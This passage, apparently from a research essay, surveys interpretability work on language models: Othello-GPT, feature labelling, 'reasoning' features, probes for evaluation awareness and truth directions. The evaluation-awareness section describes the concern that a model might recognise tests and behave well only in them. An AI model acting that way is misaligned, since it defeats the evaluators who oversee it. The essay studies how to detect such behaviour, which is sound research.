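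Probing and intervention had both supported the labels "black" and "white", but labels based on whose turn it is were better. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to predict whether a disc belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These probes worked well, and adding vectors along their directions changed the model's predictions in the expected way. Suppose a direction scores +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". A black disc that stays on the board then scores +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's, so the score reveals the disc's colour only when combined with whose turn it is. The more powerful probes could combine the two facts, which linear probes could not do. The new labels also suit the task, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both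 players when stated in terms of "mine" and "yours".

Later work examined how the model computes the state of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the usual account, in which the model first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. A 2024 post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, argued that the model does this with many separate rules, each for a small part of the board, rather than one general procedure. For example, one rule might be that if a player has just played A4, B4 holds an opponent's disc and C4 holds one of the player's own, then the disc on B4 is flipped.

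A board built from local rules can still meet both of Williams's conditions. The interventions show that later layers respond to the pattern of discs, and the predictions should get worse when the pattern is wrong. Local rules do threaten the reliability of the correspondence, since a position that none of them covers could produce a wrong board. If the model wrongly encodes a square and then predicts the moves that would be legal on the mistaken board, that is evidence that it relies on the board.

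Another test uses the fact that different orders of play can lead to the same position. Goldstein and Levinstein describe work by Vafa and colleagues (2024), who drew on a theorem from formal language theory that treats two sequences as leading to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations. A model that represents the board coherently should therefore make the same predictions after two games that reach the same position with the same player to move. Vafa and colleagues found that models that do well on the usual tests differ in how coherent their internal models are.

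Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven different language models on Othello and found that they learned very similar features of the board, so the match between the features and the board is unlikely to be a coincidence.

The structure still doesn't fix what each feature refers to. Othello's starting position looks the same after a half-turn or a reflection in either diagonal, and the rules are the same in every direction. So three other matchings of internal states to squares preserve every relation as well as the original does. Under the half-turn, the feature that Li and colleagues would assign to C5 refers to F4. The usual labels are correct only if something beyond the structure determines what the features refer to, such as players' convention of writing "C5" for a particular square.

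Whether this board is part of a world outside the text is also debatable. A program generated the 20 million games, so no physical discs were involved. Goldstein and Levinstein remark that the rules of Othello are essentially a kind of language, with grammatical and ungrammatical moves. A feature that tracks whose disc is on C5 could then be tracking a fact about grammar, much as a feature in an ordinary language model might track whether the subject of a sentence is plural. Othello-GPT shows that a network can recover a hidden state that never appears in its training text, but the moves always determine that state, whereas an email does not determine whether its writer is afraid.

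### What a map licenses

Many people, including the AI researcher Andrew Ng, have cited Othello-GPT as evidence that language models build "world models". Wu grants that the model has a meaningful representation of the board and uses it. Wu concludes that this finding supports the claim that the model can apply its board representation to untested positions, within the range that the known mechanism covers. The finding does not show that the trained model could learn the rules of another game from examples, choose informative moves to try, or remember a new game after a reset.

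Wu compares two systems with the same map of six locations and the same procedure for finding routes. They give identical answers to every question about those locations, including routes nobody has asked about before. Both then receive reports stating which of the 15 possible connections exist in a new environment. One system draws a new map from the reports, and the other keeps its old one. More questions about the old map could not have revealed this difference, because making a map requires an ability that using one does not.

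The same distinction limits what a probe or an intervention can establish about geography in a language model. Suppose researchers showed that Llama-2 places Saint-Pierre off Newfoundland and relies on that position in its answers. They could then reasonably expect it to use that position to answer questions they had not tried, such as which Canadian ports are nearest. They would need a separate experiment to test whether it could build a map of an unfamiliar island from a traveller's description, using an island that appears nowhere in its training text.

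## Surface cues and the situations they signal

Most feature labels are never tested on a case like Saint-Pierre, whose associations and location point to different places. In the passages researchers use to label a feature, a situation such as someone reasoning through a problem nearly always appears with its usual wording. Two of the best-studied examples are features for reasoning and probes meant to detect when a model is being tested.

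### Labels from the most active passages

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) introduced the practice of having a language model label a feature from the passages that activate it most. OpenAI used GPT-4 to write and score explanations of every neuron in GPT-2.

These passages show when a feature is active, but not which similar passages leave it inactive. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 activating passages for each feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of those activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with labelling scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Annotators who did not know where each text came from rated 79% of the failed passages "indistinguishable" from the feature's real examples,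 compared with 83% of the real examples themselves, so poor imitation does not explain the failures. A feature labelled "harmful requests" may therefore respond to only some harmful requests. One known cause is that a narrower feature activates instead, such as an "algebra" feature in place of a "math" feature on algebra passages.

The tests that score labels also have surface cues. In a test called fuzzing, a language model is given short passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, reconstructed the marks in about a thousand such tests for GPT-2 features. Passages that activated the feature had 1.9 marks on average, and the others had 3.6. A rule given the number of marks in the non-activating passages, but not the label, reached a balanced accuracy of 96.9%, compared with 83.8% for the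 language models given the label.

High scores on this test are therefore weak evidence that a label is right, but the labels do contain some information. After Chen removed such cues from a related test, one scorer's predictions correlated with the features' activity at 0.33 using the real labels and 0.01 using shuffled ones.

### The BERT illusion

A label can also be wrong because the search covered too narrow a range of text. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes a neuron, number 221 in BERT's last layer, that seemed to have a different meaning in each collection searched. The Quora questions that activated it most were about the meaning of particular songs. The top Wikipedia sentences were about events on particular dates, such as an air battle on 15 September 1940. The top sentences from novels were about people taking a document,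 a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a case or pocket. A researcher who had searched only one collection would have found a clear pattern and a convincing label.

The researchers then had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences from four collections. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, but in only 14% of sets chosen at random. Both also found a pattern in 82% of the sets that most activated a randomly chosen direction, though there was no reason to think such a direction was meaningful. The patterns also differed between collections, with an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

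The main explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, and each collection occupies its own region of activation space. The sentences that score highest along any direction lie at one edge of that region, so they are close together and tend to share a topic, even if the direction is unrelated to that topic. In another collection, the edge falls among sentences on a different topic. Bolukbasi and colleagues also found directions along which certain words become steadily more common within one collection but not in the others. A label for such a direction can fit only the texts the researcher searched, so they advise testing every label on several datasets.

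SAEs use a more careful method than this to choose directions, but the problem remains. Chen cites two 2026 studies, by Heap and colleagues and by Korznikov and colleagues, in which SAEs trained on networks with random weights, or built from random directions, scored close to ordinary SAEs.

### Descriptions written from activations

Some newer methods skip the search and have a language model describe the activations directly. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), for example, inserts a feature's direction into a language model trained to put such directions into words. Such a description is useful only if it contains something a reader could not have learned from the input text.

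*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two methods that describe the activations a text produces in a model. The test questions asked for facts about things the text mentioned, such as a country's currency. With Llama 3.1, the two methods answered 64% and 38% of the questions correctly, while the same model answered 64% correctly from the text alone. With Ministral, the methods got 61% and 27%, compared with 68% from the text alone.

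The researchers then trained a model on facts about invented people and had a second model, which had not been trained on those facts, describe the first one's activations. The second model got none of the facts right. When only the describing model was trained on the facts, it answered correctly between 12% and 50% of the time, depending on the method and the question. A fluent description may therefore come from the describing model's own training rather than from the activations.

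Newer evidence on the other side comes from the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of a model turns an activation into a short text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 ways they phrased the question, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the original text.

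The descriptions evidently contained information that Qwen had extracted from the text but left out of its answers. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone, so a more capable model could have found that information without the activations. Such descriptions can help show what information a model has extracted, but they do not establish what an activation refers to, since an accurate reconstruction requires only that the description identify the activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a false description can do that too, just as "the man drinking wine" can pick out a man whose glass contains grape juice.

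### Testing "reasoning" features

Several research teams have used SAEs to look for features involved in reasoning. They typically compare text in which someone works through a problem with text in which nobody does, and keep the features whose activations differ most. But worked solutions also contain more words like "wait", "but" and "let". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such features respond to the reasoning or to these words, across 22 combinations of model, layer and set of reasoning texts.

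They began with the standard comparison, known as contrastive selection. The reasoning texts were worked solutions to hard mathematics problems or answers to general questions with the reasoning written out, and the other texts came from a large general collection. For each feature, they took the highest activation in each text and computed

d = (mean on reasoning texts − mean on other texts) / pooled standard deviation.

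This measure, Cohen's d, gives the difference in units of the ordinary variation between texts. The 100 features with the highest d became the candidates, and their average d was between 0.68 and 1.04 in the main configurations. These are medium to large differences by the usual standards, and many earlier studies had ended their analysis at about this point.

The researchers then used token injection. For each candidate, they found the tokens that activated it most in the reasoning texts and inserted a few of them into the non-reasoning texts, singly, as short phrases, or with the words that usually precede them. The altered texts still contained no reasoning, but between 45% and 90% of the candidates in each configuration became significantly more active.

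That range includes small effects, since a d of 0.2 was enough to count. In the configuration with the lowest total, 23 of the 100 candidates showed a large effect (0.8 or more), 6 a medium one and 16 a small one. But the average effect of injection ranged from 0.52 to 1.47 across configurations, about as large as the differences used to select the features, so a few words could change these features' activity about as much as a whole passage of reasoning did.

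Some candidates hardly responded to injected tokens. The researchers tested 248 of these with counterexamples written by another language model, Gemini 3 Pro. It examined the passages that activated a feature, guessed what the feature was detecting, and wrote two kinds of text:

- Texts that fitted the guess but contained no reasoning. These counted if the feature's activity exceeded half its maximum on the reasoning texts.
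- Paraphrases of the feature's most activating passages that kept the reasoning but changed the wording. These counted if the activity fell below 5% of that maximum.

Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three examples of each kind, and then used all the evidence to classify the feature. It classified none of the 248 features as a genuine reasoning feature. Some responded to openings such as "Let's break down", and others to the formal style of "We are given".

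The researchers also steered one model with its top three candidate features, but its accuracy on two difficult benchmarks did not improve. Steering with one of the features lowered its accuracy on science questions from 37.9% to 13.6%. As the researchers acknowledge, this is weak evidence either way, because changing a model's wording can affect its scores and strong steering can disrupt it in many ways.

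### Why a sparse code keeps the cue

Ma and colleagues also proved a theorem that suggests why SAEs might favour cues. They treat an activation on reasoning text as the sum of two parts:

h = a v₁ + b g.

The first part is a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", with direction v₁ and strength a. The second part stands for everything that varies between passages that reason equally well in different words and steps. Its strength is b, and g is spread at random over k − 1 other directions, with an average squared length of 1. The dictionary W contains all k directions, at right angles to one another, so it could rebuild the activation perfectly. The code z minimises the usual SAE objective,

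‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

Because the directions are at right angles, the best value for each entry of z can be found separately. The penalty moves every entry towards zero by λ/2, and any entry smaller than that becomes exactly zero. The entry for the cue is therefore

z₁ = max(a − λ/2, 0),

while the expected total for all the others satisfies

E[z₂² + … + z_k²] ≤ b² √(2/π) e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b).

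A strong enough cue loses only a fixed amount of strength, but the varied part disappears exponentially fast as it spreads over more directions. Suppose a and b are both 1, λ is 0.5 and the varied part covers 100 directions. The cue keeps 0.75 of its strength, or 56% of its squared length. Each of the other entries has a typical size of 0.1, well below the cut-off of 0.25. Here u is 2.5, so on average at most 1.4% of the varied part's squared length remains. A similar result holds for SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest entries and set the rest to zero.

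The proof does not require v₁ to be a word. If all passages of reasoning shared a direction of their own, such as one for drawing an inference, the penalty would preserve it as readily as it preserves "wait". The theorem shows that a sparse code favours whatever stays the same, and it assumes that only the cue does. Experiments are needed to determine whether reasoning also has a stable direction, and Ma and colleagues present the theorem as a motivation for theirs.

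### Are the criteria too strict?

Ma and colleagues counted a feature as genuine only if it was reliably active on reasoning and much less active on other text. It also had to stay inactive on phrases that merely sound like reasoning, and stay active when a paraphrase kept the logic but changed the words. They call this definition "intentionally strict". There are three reasons to think a feature could fail it and still refer to reasoning.

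A representation can be wrong, so a feature could refer to reasoning and still make mistakes. An opponent with ten attempts to find three mistakes of each kind will often succeed, which shows that the feature can be fooled but not how often it is wrong on ordinary text. As a control, researchers could run the same procedure on features with less disputed labels, such as "text in French". If those failed too, the score of zero out of 248 would be stronger evidence about the procedure than about reasoning.

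A model may also spread reasoning over many features, each covering one kind of step. A paraphrase that turns a proof by contradiction into a direct proof could then stop one of these features from activating, even though both proofs involve reasoning. Tian and colleagues' results suggest that features often cover only part of what their labels describe. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out distributed representations, or single features that respond both to cues and to some aspect of reasoning.

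Finally, the models in these tests read reasoning that was already written and did not solve the problems themselves. A feature that is active while a model works something out might be inactive while it reads someone else's solution. A feature could also be active while a model recites a memorised proof without working anything out. "Reasoning feature" could therefore mean a feature for reasoning described in the text or for reasoning done by the model, and these experiments test only the first.

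All three objections apply mainly to the score of zero. The injection results do not depend on a standard of perfection. They show that, for many features, inserting a few words is enough to reproduce the difference used to label them as reasoning features. Contrastive selection is therefore inadequate evidence that a feature represents reasoning, even if a better method later finds one that does.

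### Probes for being tested

A similar problem affects research on evaluation awareness, a language model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. Developers worry that a model with this ability might behave well only in tests. Researchers have looked for this ability inside models by training probes to separate benchmark questions from users' requests. But benchmark questions also look different, since many have lettered options or a fixed layout.

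In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated the two properties by building a dataset with all four combinations of format and context. She trained one probe in the standard way, on benchmark questions and ordinary requests only. She trained a second, "paired" probe on all four groups, so that format no longer predicted the right answer. Both probes read the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token of the prompt. The table gives the share of each group that each probe classified as evaluation.

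| | Evaluation context | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K. Standard probe: 98.8%. Paired probe: 98.5% | Users' requests from ShareGPT, rewritten as benchmark questions. Standard probe: 94.5%. Paired probe: 7.2% |
| Free-form text | Opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue benchmark. Standard probe: 0.0%. Paired probe: 100.0% | Users' requests from ShareGPT. Standard probe: 0.0%. Paired probe: 0.0% |

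Comparing all four groups separates the effects of format and context. For the standard probe, changing the format from free-form to benchmark while keeping the context fixed raises the share by 98.8 points in one column and 94.5 in the other, an average of about 97. Changing the context while keeping the format fixed raises it by 4.3 points in one row and 0 in the other, an average of about 2. For the paired probe, the averages are about 3 points for format and 96 for context. The standard probe's near-perfect accuracy on its usual data could not have shown which property had the larger effect, because format and context always changed together in that data.

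Devbunova ruled out some other explanations. She trained the standard probe on two groups of prompts matched for length. She also rewrote ordinary requests in an academic tone without changing their format, and the probe classified almost none of them as evaluation. The results were much the same in every layer she reported.

### What the second probe tracks

Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned the concept of evaluation, but her design supports a weaker conclusion, because whether a prompt is an evaluation still correlates with its source. Every ordinary request came from ShareGPT, whatever its format, and every free-form evaluation prompt came from MuTual. A probe could therefore succeed by recognising the subjects ShareGPT users ask about, without representing anything about tests.

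Each row also contains more specific cues. In the benchmark row, the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote all the ordinary requests, so its style could distinguish them from the original benchmark questions. In the free-form row, the MuTual lines are shorter than the ShareGPT requests and come from dialogues between people. The paired probe did well on prompts it had not seen in training, but these came from the same sources as the training prompts.

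Devbunova also tried both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests for testing a model's safety. Although these are evaluation prompts, neither probe classified any of them as evaluation. Perhaps nothing in a bare harmful request reveals that it is part of a test. Still, this is the closest the study comes to testing the paired probe on a new source, and the result does not support the label "evaluation".

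A better dataset would have several sources in each of the four groups, and researchers would leave some sources out of training. If the probe also worked on those sources, that would be much better evidence that it tracks something tests have in common.

Even then, the second probe's success would not show that the first detected evaluation context, because the two may read different internal representations. Suppose one neuron is active for benchmark format and another for evaluation context. In the standard training data the two neurons are always active together, so a probe can use either or both, and the weights (1, 0) work as well as (0, 1). Once the data include all four combinations, only (0, 1) works. The network is unchanged, but the new probe reads the context neuron, whereas the first may have read the format neuron.

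A layer with thousands of neurons may contain many such alternatives. Researchers could compare the two probes' directions, or erase the first direction and check whether the second probe still works. If it does, the paired probe detects a second feature, and its success does not show that the first one referred to evaluation. Evidence about the effects of steering with the first direction would then not carry over to the second.

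### More than one kind of evaluation awareness

Which models appear to have evaluation awareness also depends on how it is measured. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., 2026) compared six measures across 37 open models. These included how well a model classifies transcripts when asked, how well a probe can classify prompts from the model's activations, and how much the model's willingness to help with harmful requests depends on whether the prompt describes them as real or hypothetical. Only one of the 15 correlations between pairs of measures was significant: models that were better at recognising tests were less affected by how a harmful request was framed (ρ = −0.79).

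Models' own answers depended heavily on format. On ordinary transcripts, the best model reached an AUROC of 0.71, and people reached 0.82. On Devbunova's four groups, the best model reached 0.62, and several models that had done well on the ordinary transcripts fell to around 0.5, which is chance.

Probes seemed more robust. When Nayan and colleagues reworded a set of questions, one model's accuracy fell from 58% to 34%, but a probe trained on the original wording still had an AUROC of at least 0.98. They infer that the model has an internal code for evaluation that does not depend on format. But rewording a question usually leaves its subject unchanged, so a probe that had only learned which subjects come up in tests would also do well on the reworded questions.

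They also tested whether a direction that separates evaluation from deployment affects behaviour, by steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along it in three layers at once. Steering changed the model's behaviour on three tasks, while random vectors of matched size had no such effect. However, one of the changes fits the "evaluation" label poorly. Steering towards "evaluation" made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, whereas in a separate experiment with 35 models, telling them that a grader would assess the response lowered the average compliance rate from 18% to 13%. If the direction represented being assessed, one would expect steering and telling to have similar effects. The comparison is loose, since one result concerns a single model and the other an average, but other labels, such as "artificial" or "hypothetical", remain possible.

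Šekrst and Geld make the same point about Anthropic's evidence. Descriptions from natural language autoencoders more often mention being tested when the model is being evaluated than when it is in real use, and this difference changes as expected when researchers steer the model or make the prompts more realistic. The same results would appear if the underlying state represented how artificial the prompt was.

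### Crossing cue and situation

These studies suggest a general procedure for deciding whether a feature refers to a situation or to a cue that usually accompanies it. It has three steps:

1. Vary the cue without the situation. Insert "wait" into a recipe, or rewrite a user's request as an exam question. If the feature becomes active, the cue is sufficient.
2. Vary the situation without the cue. Paraphrase a proof so that it contains none of the usual phrases, or write a test that looks like an ordinary request. If the feature is inactive, the situation is not sufficient.
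3. Check use. Change the feature's activity and see whether the output changes as it should if the model were in that situation, in a case where the cue would predict something else.

The first two steps together make a crossed design, in which every value of one property occurs with every value of the other. The two properties then vary independently, so a feature cannot follow one merely by following the other. A feature that fails only the second step may still refer to the situation but detect just some of its forms. A feature that fails both steps is much more likely to refer to the cue.

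Crossed designs can also reveal cues that researchers weren't looking for. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) took transcripts of real use from six AI models and had each model judge how test-like all six sets seemed. Although every transcript showed real use, the model that produced it accounted for 11% of the variation in these judgements, and all six judges found the transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like. Replacing up to nine of the last messages in each conversation did not remove the difference. A probe trained on tests of one model and conversations with another might therefore learn to recognise the model.

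A feature can respond to a situation only through the text, so in the second step researchers can remove the usual cues but not all of them. They can still show that a feature responds to many different signs of the same situation, including signs from sources that were not used to find the feature. By Dretske's reasoning about the snake, the more varied those signs are, the better the case that the feature refers to the situation.

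## Truth, belief and likelihood

No particular wording marks a statement as true. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" contain the same kinds of words in the same order, so a feature that separates them cannot be responding to a stock phrase like "wait". Researchers have found directions in activation space that separate true statements from false ones, sometimes almost perfectly, and hope to use them as lie detectors. But truth is usually correlated with other properties, so a "truth direction" could refer to any of them.

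| Rival to truth | A case in which it differs from truth |
|---|---|
| What the model takes to be true | A fact that the model has wrong |
| What most people believe | A popular misconception, such as that goldfish forget everything within seconds |
| What is likely to be written | A quiz in which every earlier answer was wrong |
| What the portrayed speaker would assert | A flat-earther's reply to a question about the shape of the Earth |

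### Eliciting latent knowledge

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a version of this problem in a 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security cameras will show. A thief might take the diamond and tamper with a camera so the picture looks normal. The system's internal states may contain information that the diamond is gone, so its developers train a "reporter" to read those states and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

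The developers can grade the reporter only on cases that people can check. A reporter that translates what the system has computed will do well on those cases, but so will one that predicts what a person watching the cameras would conclude. The two give different answers only when the cameras mislead people, and in those cases nobody has the right answers to train on.

A truth probe is a very simple reporter. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the main difficulty as finding patterns that still work on questions whose answers human evaluators cannot verify.

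### The first truth probes

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small neural network to classify statements as true or false from the activations of two language models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) reports that they tried five of each model's 32 layers and trained the classifier on five topics before testing it on a sixth, so that it could not succeed by learning the facts of one topic. According to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), the classifier reached 71% accuracy, compared with 53% when the researchers gave the model five examples and asked it directly.

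None of their statements contained a negation. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, the classifier's accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when they trained it on some other negated sentences. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) conclude more generally that accuracy on a dataset cannot show whether a classifier is detecting truth or something else that coincides with truth in that dataset.

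Burns and colleagues tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two statements, one answering "Yes" and the other "No". It first removes the average difference between the two groups, so that the probe cannot simply detect the word "Yes". The probe then gives each statement a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises the average of

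(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1, and the second penalises a probe that gives both statements a probability of 0.5. A probe that tracks truth satisfies both terms, because exactly one of the two statements is true.

Any other property that holds for exactly one of the two answers also gives a loss of zero. Suppose a character called Alice has an opinion on every question, and a probe gives 1 to the answer she favours and 0 to the other. The first term of the loss is then (1 − 1)² = 0 and the second is also 0, however often Alice is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). When they added a character's opinion to the prompts, unsupervised probes tended to predict that opinion instead of the right answer. As *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised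 Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains, the method finds the most prominent difference that remains after the "Yes"/"No" difference is removed, which need not be knowledge.

### What reverses under "not"

Marks and Tegmark (2023) returned to labelled data but made the statements simpler and less ambiguous. Their datasets include statements about the locations of cities and the meanings of Spanish words, each with a negated version. Their "mass-mean" probe is the vector from the average activation on false statements to the average activation on true ones. They also shifted a model's activations along this direction while it judged whether statements were true, which caused it to treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

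These probes do not depend on wording alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier on the short word sequences in the same statements, with no access to a language model. After training on affirmative and negated statements about cities, the classifier scored 0.50, which is chance, on negated statements about translations. Probes that read activations scored 0.96 and 0.99. The probes could still be tracking likelihood, however, because a language model has learned from its training text how often people write "Paris" near "France", and the classifier could not learn this from the sentences in these datasets.

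Probes trained only on affirmative statements still often failed on negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) explained the failure with two directions instead of one. In their account, a statement's activation is roughly

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P,

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction t_G separates true from false in both kinds of sentence. The direction t_P also separates them, but the other way round when the sentence contains "not".

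| Statement | Truth (τ) | Polarity (p) | What t_P follows (τp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | −1 |

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured how much of the truth-related variation in activations t_P and t_G each explain across the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, the share was about 0.38 for t_P and 0.1 for t_G. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied, it was about 0.33 for each. In later layers, t_G explained the larger share.

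This explains why a probe trained on affirmative statements can fail on negated ones. In affirmative statements, the components along the two directions always have the same sign, so the probe learns roughly the sum of the directions, t_G + t_P. If the directions are at right angles, a true negated statement then scores |t_G|² − |t_P|² relative to the average, which is negative whenever t_P is longer than t_G. Poulis and colleagues found this reversal between layers 4 and 10, where probes that were nearly perfect on affirmative statements had an AUROC close to 0 on negated ones, so they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones.

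Their conclusion that early probes mainly capture polarity, meaning whether a sentence is affirmative, is slightly off, because a direction that registered only the word "not" could not distinguish "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Japan". The table shows that t_P tracks whether the city and the country belong together, whatever the sentence says about them. It therefore probably refers to an association between two names, which a model could learn from how often they occur together. In affirmative sentences this association matches truth, so a researcher who studied only those sentences at layer 7 would have labelled the direction "truth".

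Models also differ in whether they have a direction that separates true statements from false ones even when the statements are negated. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes did better than chance on none of the topics for Llama-2-7B, on four for Llama-3.1-8B and on all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Better than chance is a weak standard, but the trend suggests that Levinstein and Herrmann's negative result was partly due to the models they tested. When Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights, AUROC on one topic fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes were detecting something the model had learned.

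### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that an internal representation should meet, to a reasonable degree, to count as a belief. The standards overlap with Harding's criteria, but coherence and uniformity are new.

| Standard | What it requires | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The decoded answers are mostly right on settled facts that the model should know | The views of a speaker who is wrong about those facts |
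| Coherence | The answers stay consistent under negation, rewording and combination with "and" or "or" | Association between names; the likelihood of a particular wording |
| Uniformity | The same decoding method works on every subject | Cues that belong to one topic |
| Use | The model relies on the representation, as one relies on a belief, in producing its output | Properties that the model encodes but does not act on |

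An accuracy test can rule out that a feature tracks what a speaker believes only if the test includes mistaken speakers, and most truth datasets consist of statements with no speaker. It also cannot rule out that the feature tracks what most people believe, because the test needs facts that nobody seriously disputes, and most people believe those. Herrmann and Levinstein give "true and believed by most Westerners" as an example of a property that would pass the test.

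Requiring coherence rules out sentence likelihood as what a feature represents, because a clumsy paraphrase of a true claim is less likely than the original. It does not rule out a character's opinions or truth within a story, which can be perfectly consistent. Herrmann and Levinstein say that "believed by most Westerners" would also pass, but strictly it may not. If Ana and Ben believe one claim, and Ben and Cleo believe another, most of the three believe each claim, but only Ben believes both. Such conflicts arise only over disputed claims, which are hard to include in a test that also measures accuracy.

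Uniformity rules out the fewest candidates, because majority belief, likelihood and a speaker's opinions all apply to every subject. Herrmann and Levinstein describe it as a pragmatic requirement. A model might track truth differently for each subject, but then nobody could decode its beliefs about a new subject.

Testing how a model uses a direction could rule out that the direction represents only how likely people are to write a sentence. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a user going out in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Suppose a researcher changes the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, and the model then recommends the newspaper. If the direction represented only how likely people are to write that sentence, the recommendation would have little reason to change. But it might well change if the direction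 represented what most people believe, so the test wouldn't rule out that interpretation. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that there is no general test for use yet, because a belief's effect on the output also depends on whatever else the model is computing. For example, a truthful model and a deceptive one would both benefit from a true belief but would write different things.

### When the speaker changes

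A chatbot can play many characters, so a feature that seems to represent truth may well represent what the current character believes. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate correct from incorrect yes-or-no answers to questions about basic science and similar facts. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave two examples of reversed answers. The probe's scores also reversed, which suggested that it had learned to detect which answer the situation called for.

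They therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, so that the probe had to classify a fact the same way whichever answer the user wanted. The probe still failed in longer conversations. In one, the model praised the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. By the end, false answers about chakras scored as more factual than true ones, while scores on general science hardly changed. In another, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the scores on that topic swung back and forth each time the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories written at the user's request had a much weaker effect on the scores.

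These results fit the portrayed speaker best, because neither the facts nor a settled opinion changes with every turn in a debate. The chakra conversation is stronger evidence than the one about the model's consciousness, where it is unclear which answers are correct. *Not One Belief* (2026) found something similar in ordinary question answering with Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers trained a probe on the model's first answers and left it unchanged as the user continued the conversation. The probe's scores moved with whichever answer the model kept.

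In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) reached nearly the opposite result. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin, and scored false statements that the character would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". On their scale, 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 is the average score of true ones. Fine-tuning the model on a character's answers made it identify as that character 98% of the time, but raised the scores of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. A more thorough form of character training raised them by 0.12. Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task makes a model behave badly in general, produced the largest change. It raised the scores of false claims denying or endorsing historical atrocities by 0.28.

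Lampinen and colleagues scored an answer that the model appeared to give, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues placed the statement in the user's message. A direction that tracks the current speaker need not change for a sentence that somebody else says. This cannot fully explain the different results, though, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved the statements into the model's own turn. The claims in the chakra conversation also developed over many messages, while a persona prompt only describes a character. Neither study varied these conditions separately.

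Sturgeon and colleagues also looked for a representation of what people of an era believed. They trained a second probe to separate falsehoods that a character would have accepted from falsehoods on similar topics that the character would have rejected. It was 95.2% accurate, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). The truth probe gave both groups of falsehoods similarly low scores, −1.10 and −0.97, compared with +0.41 for statements that were accepted then and are still true. The model therefore has information about what people of an era believed that the truth probe barely uses.

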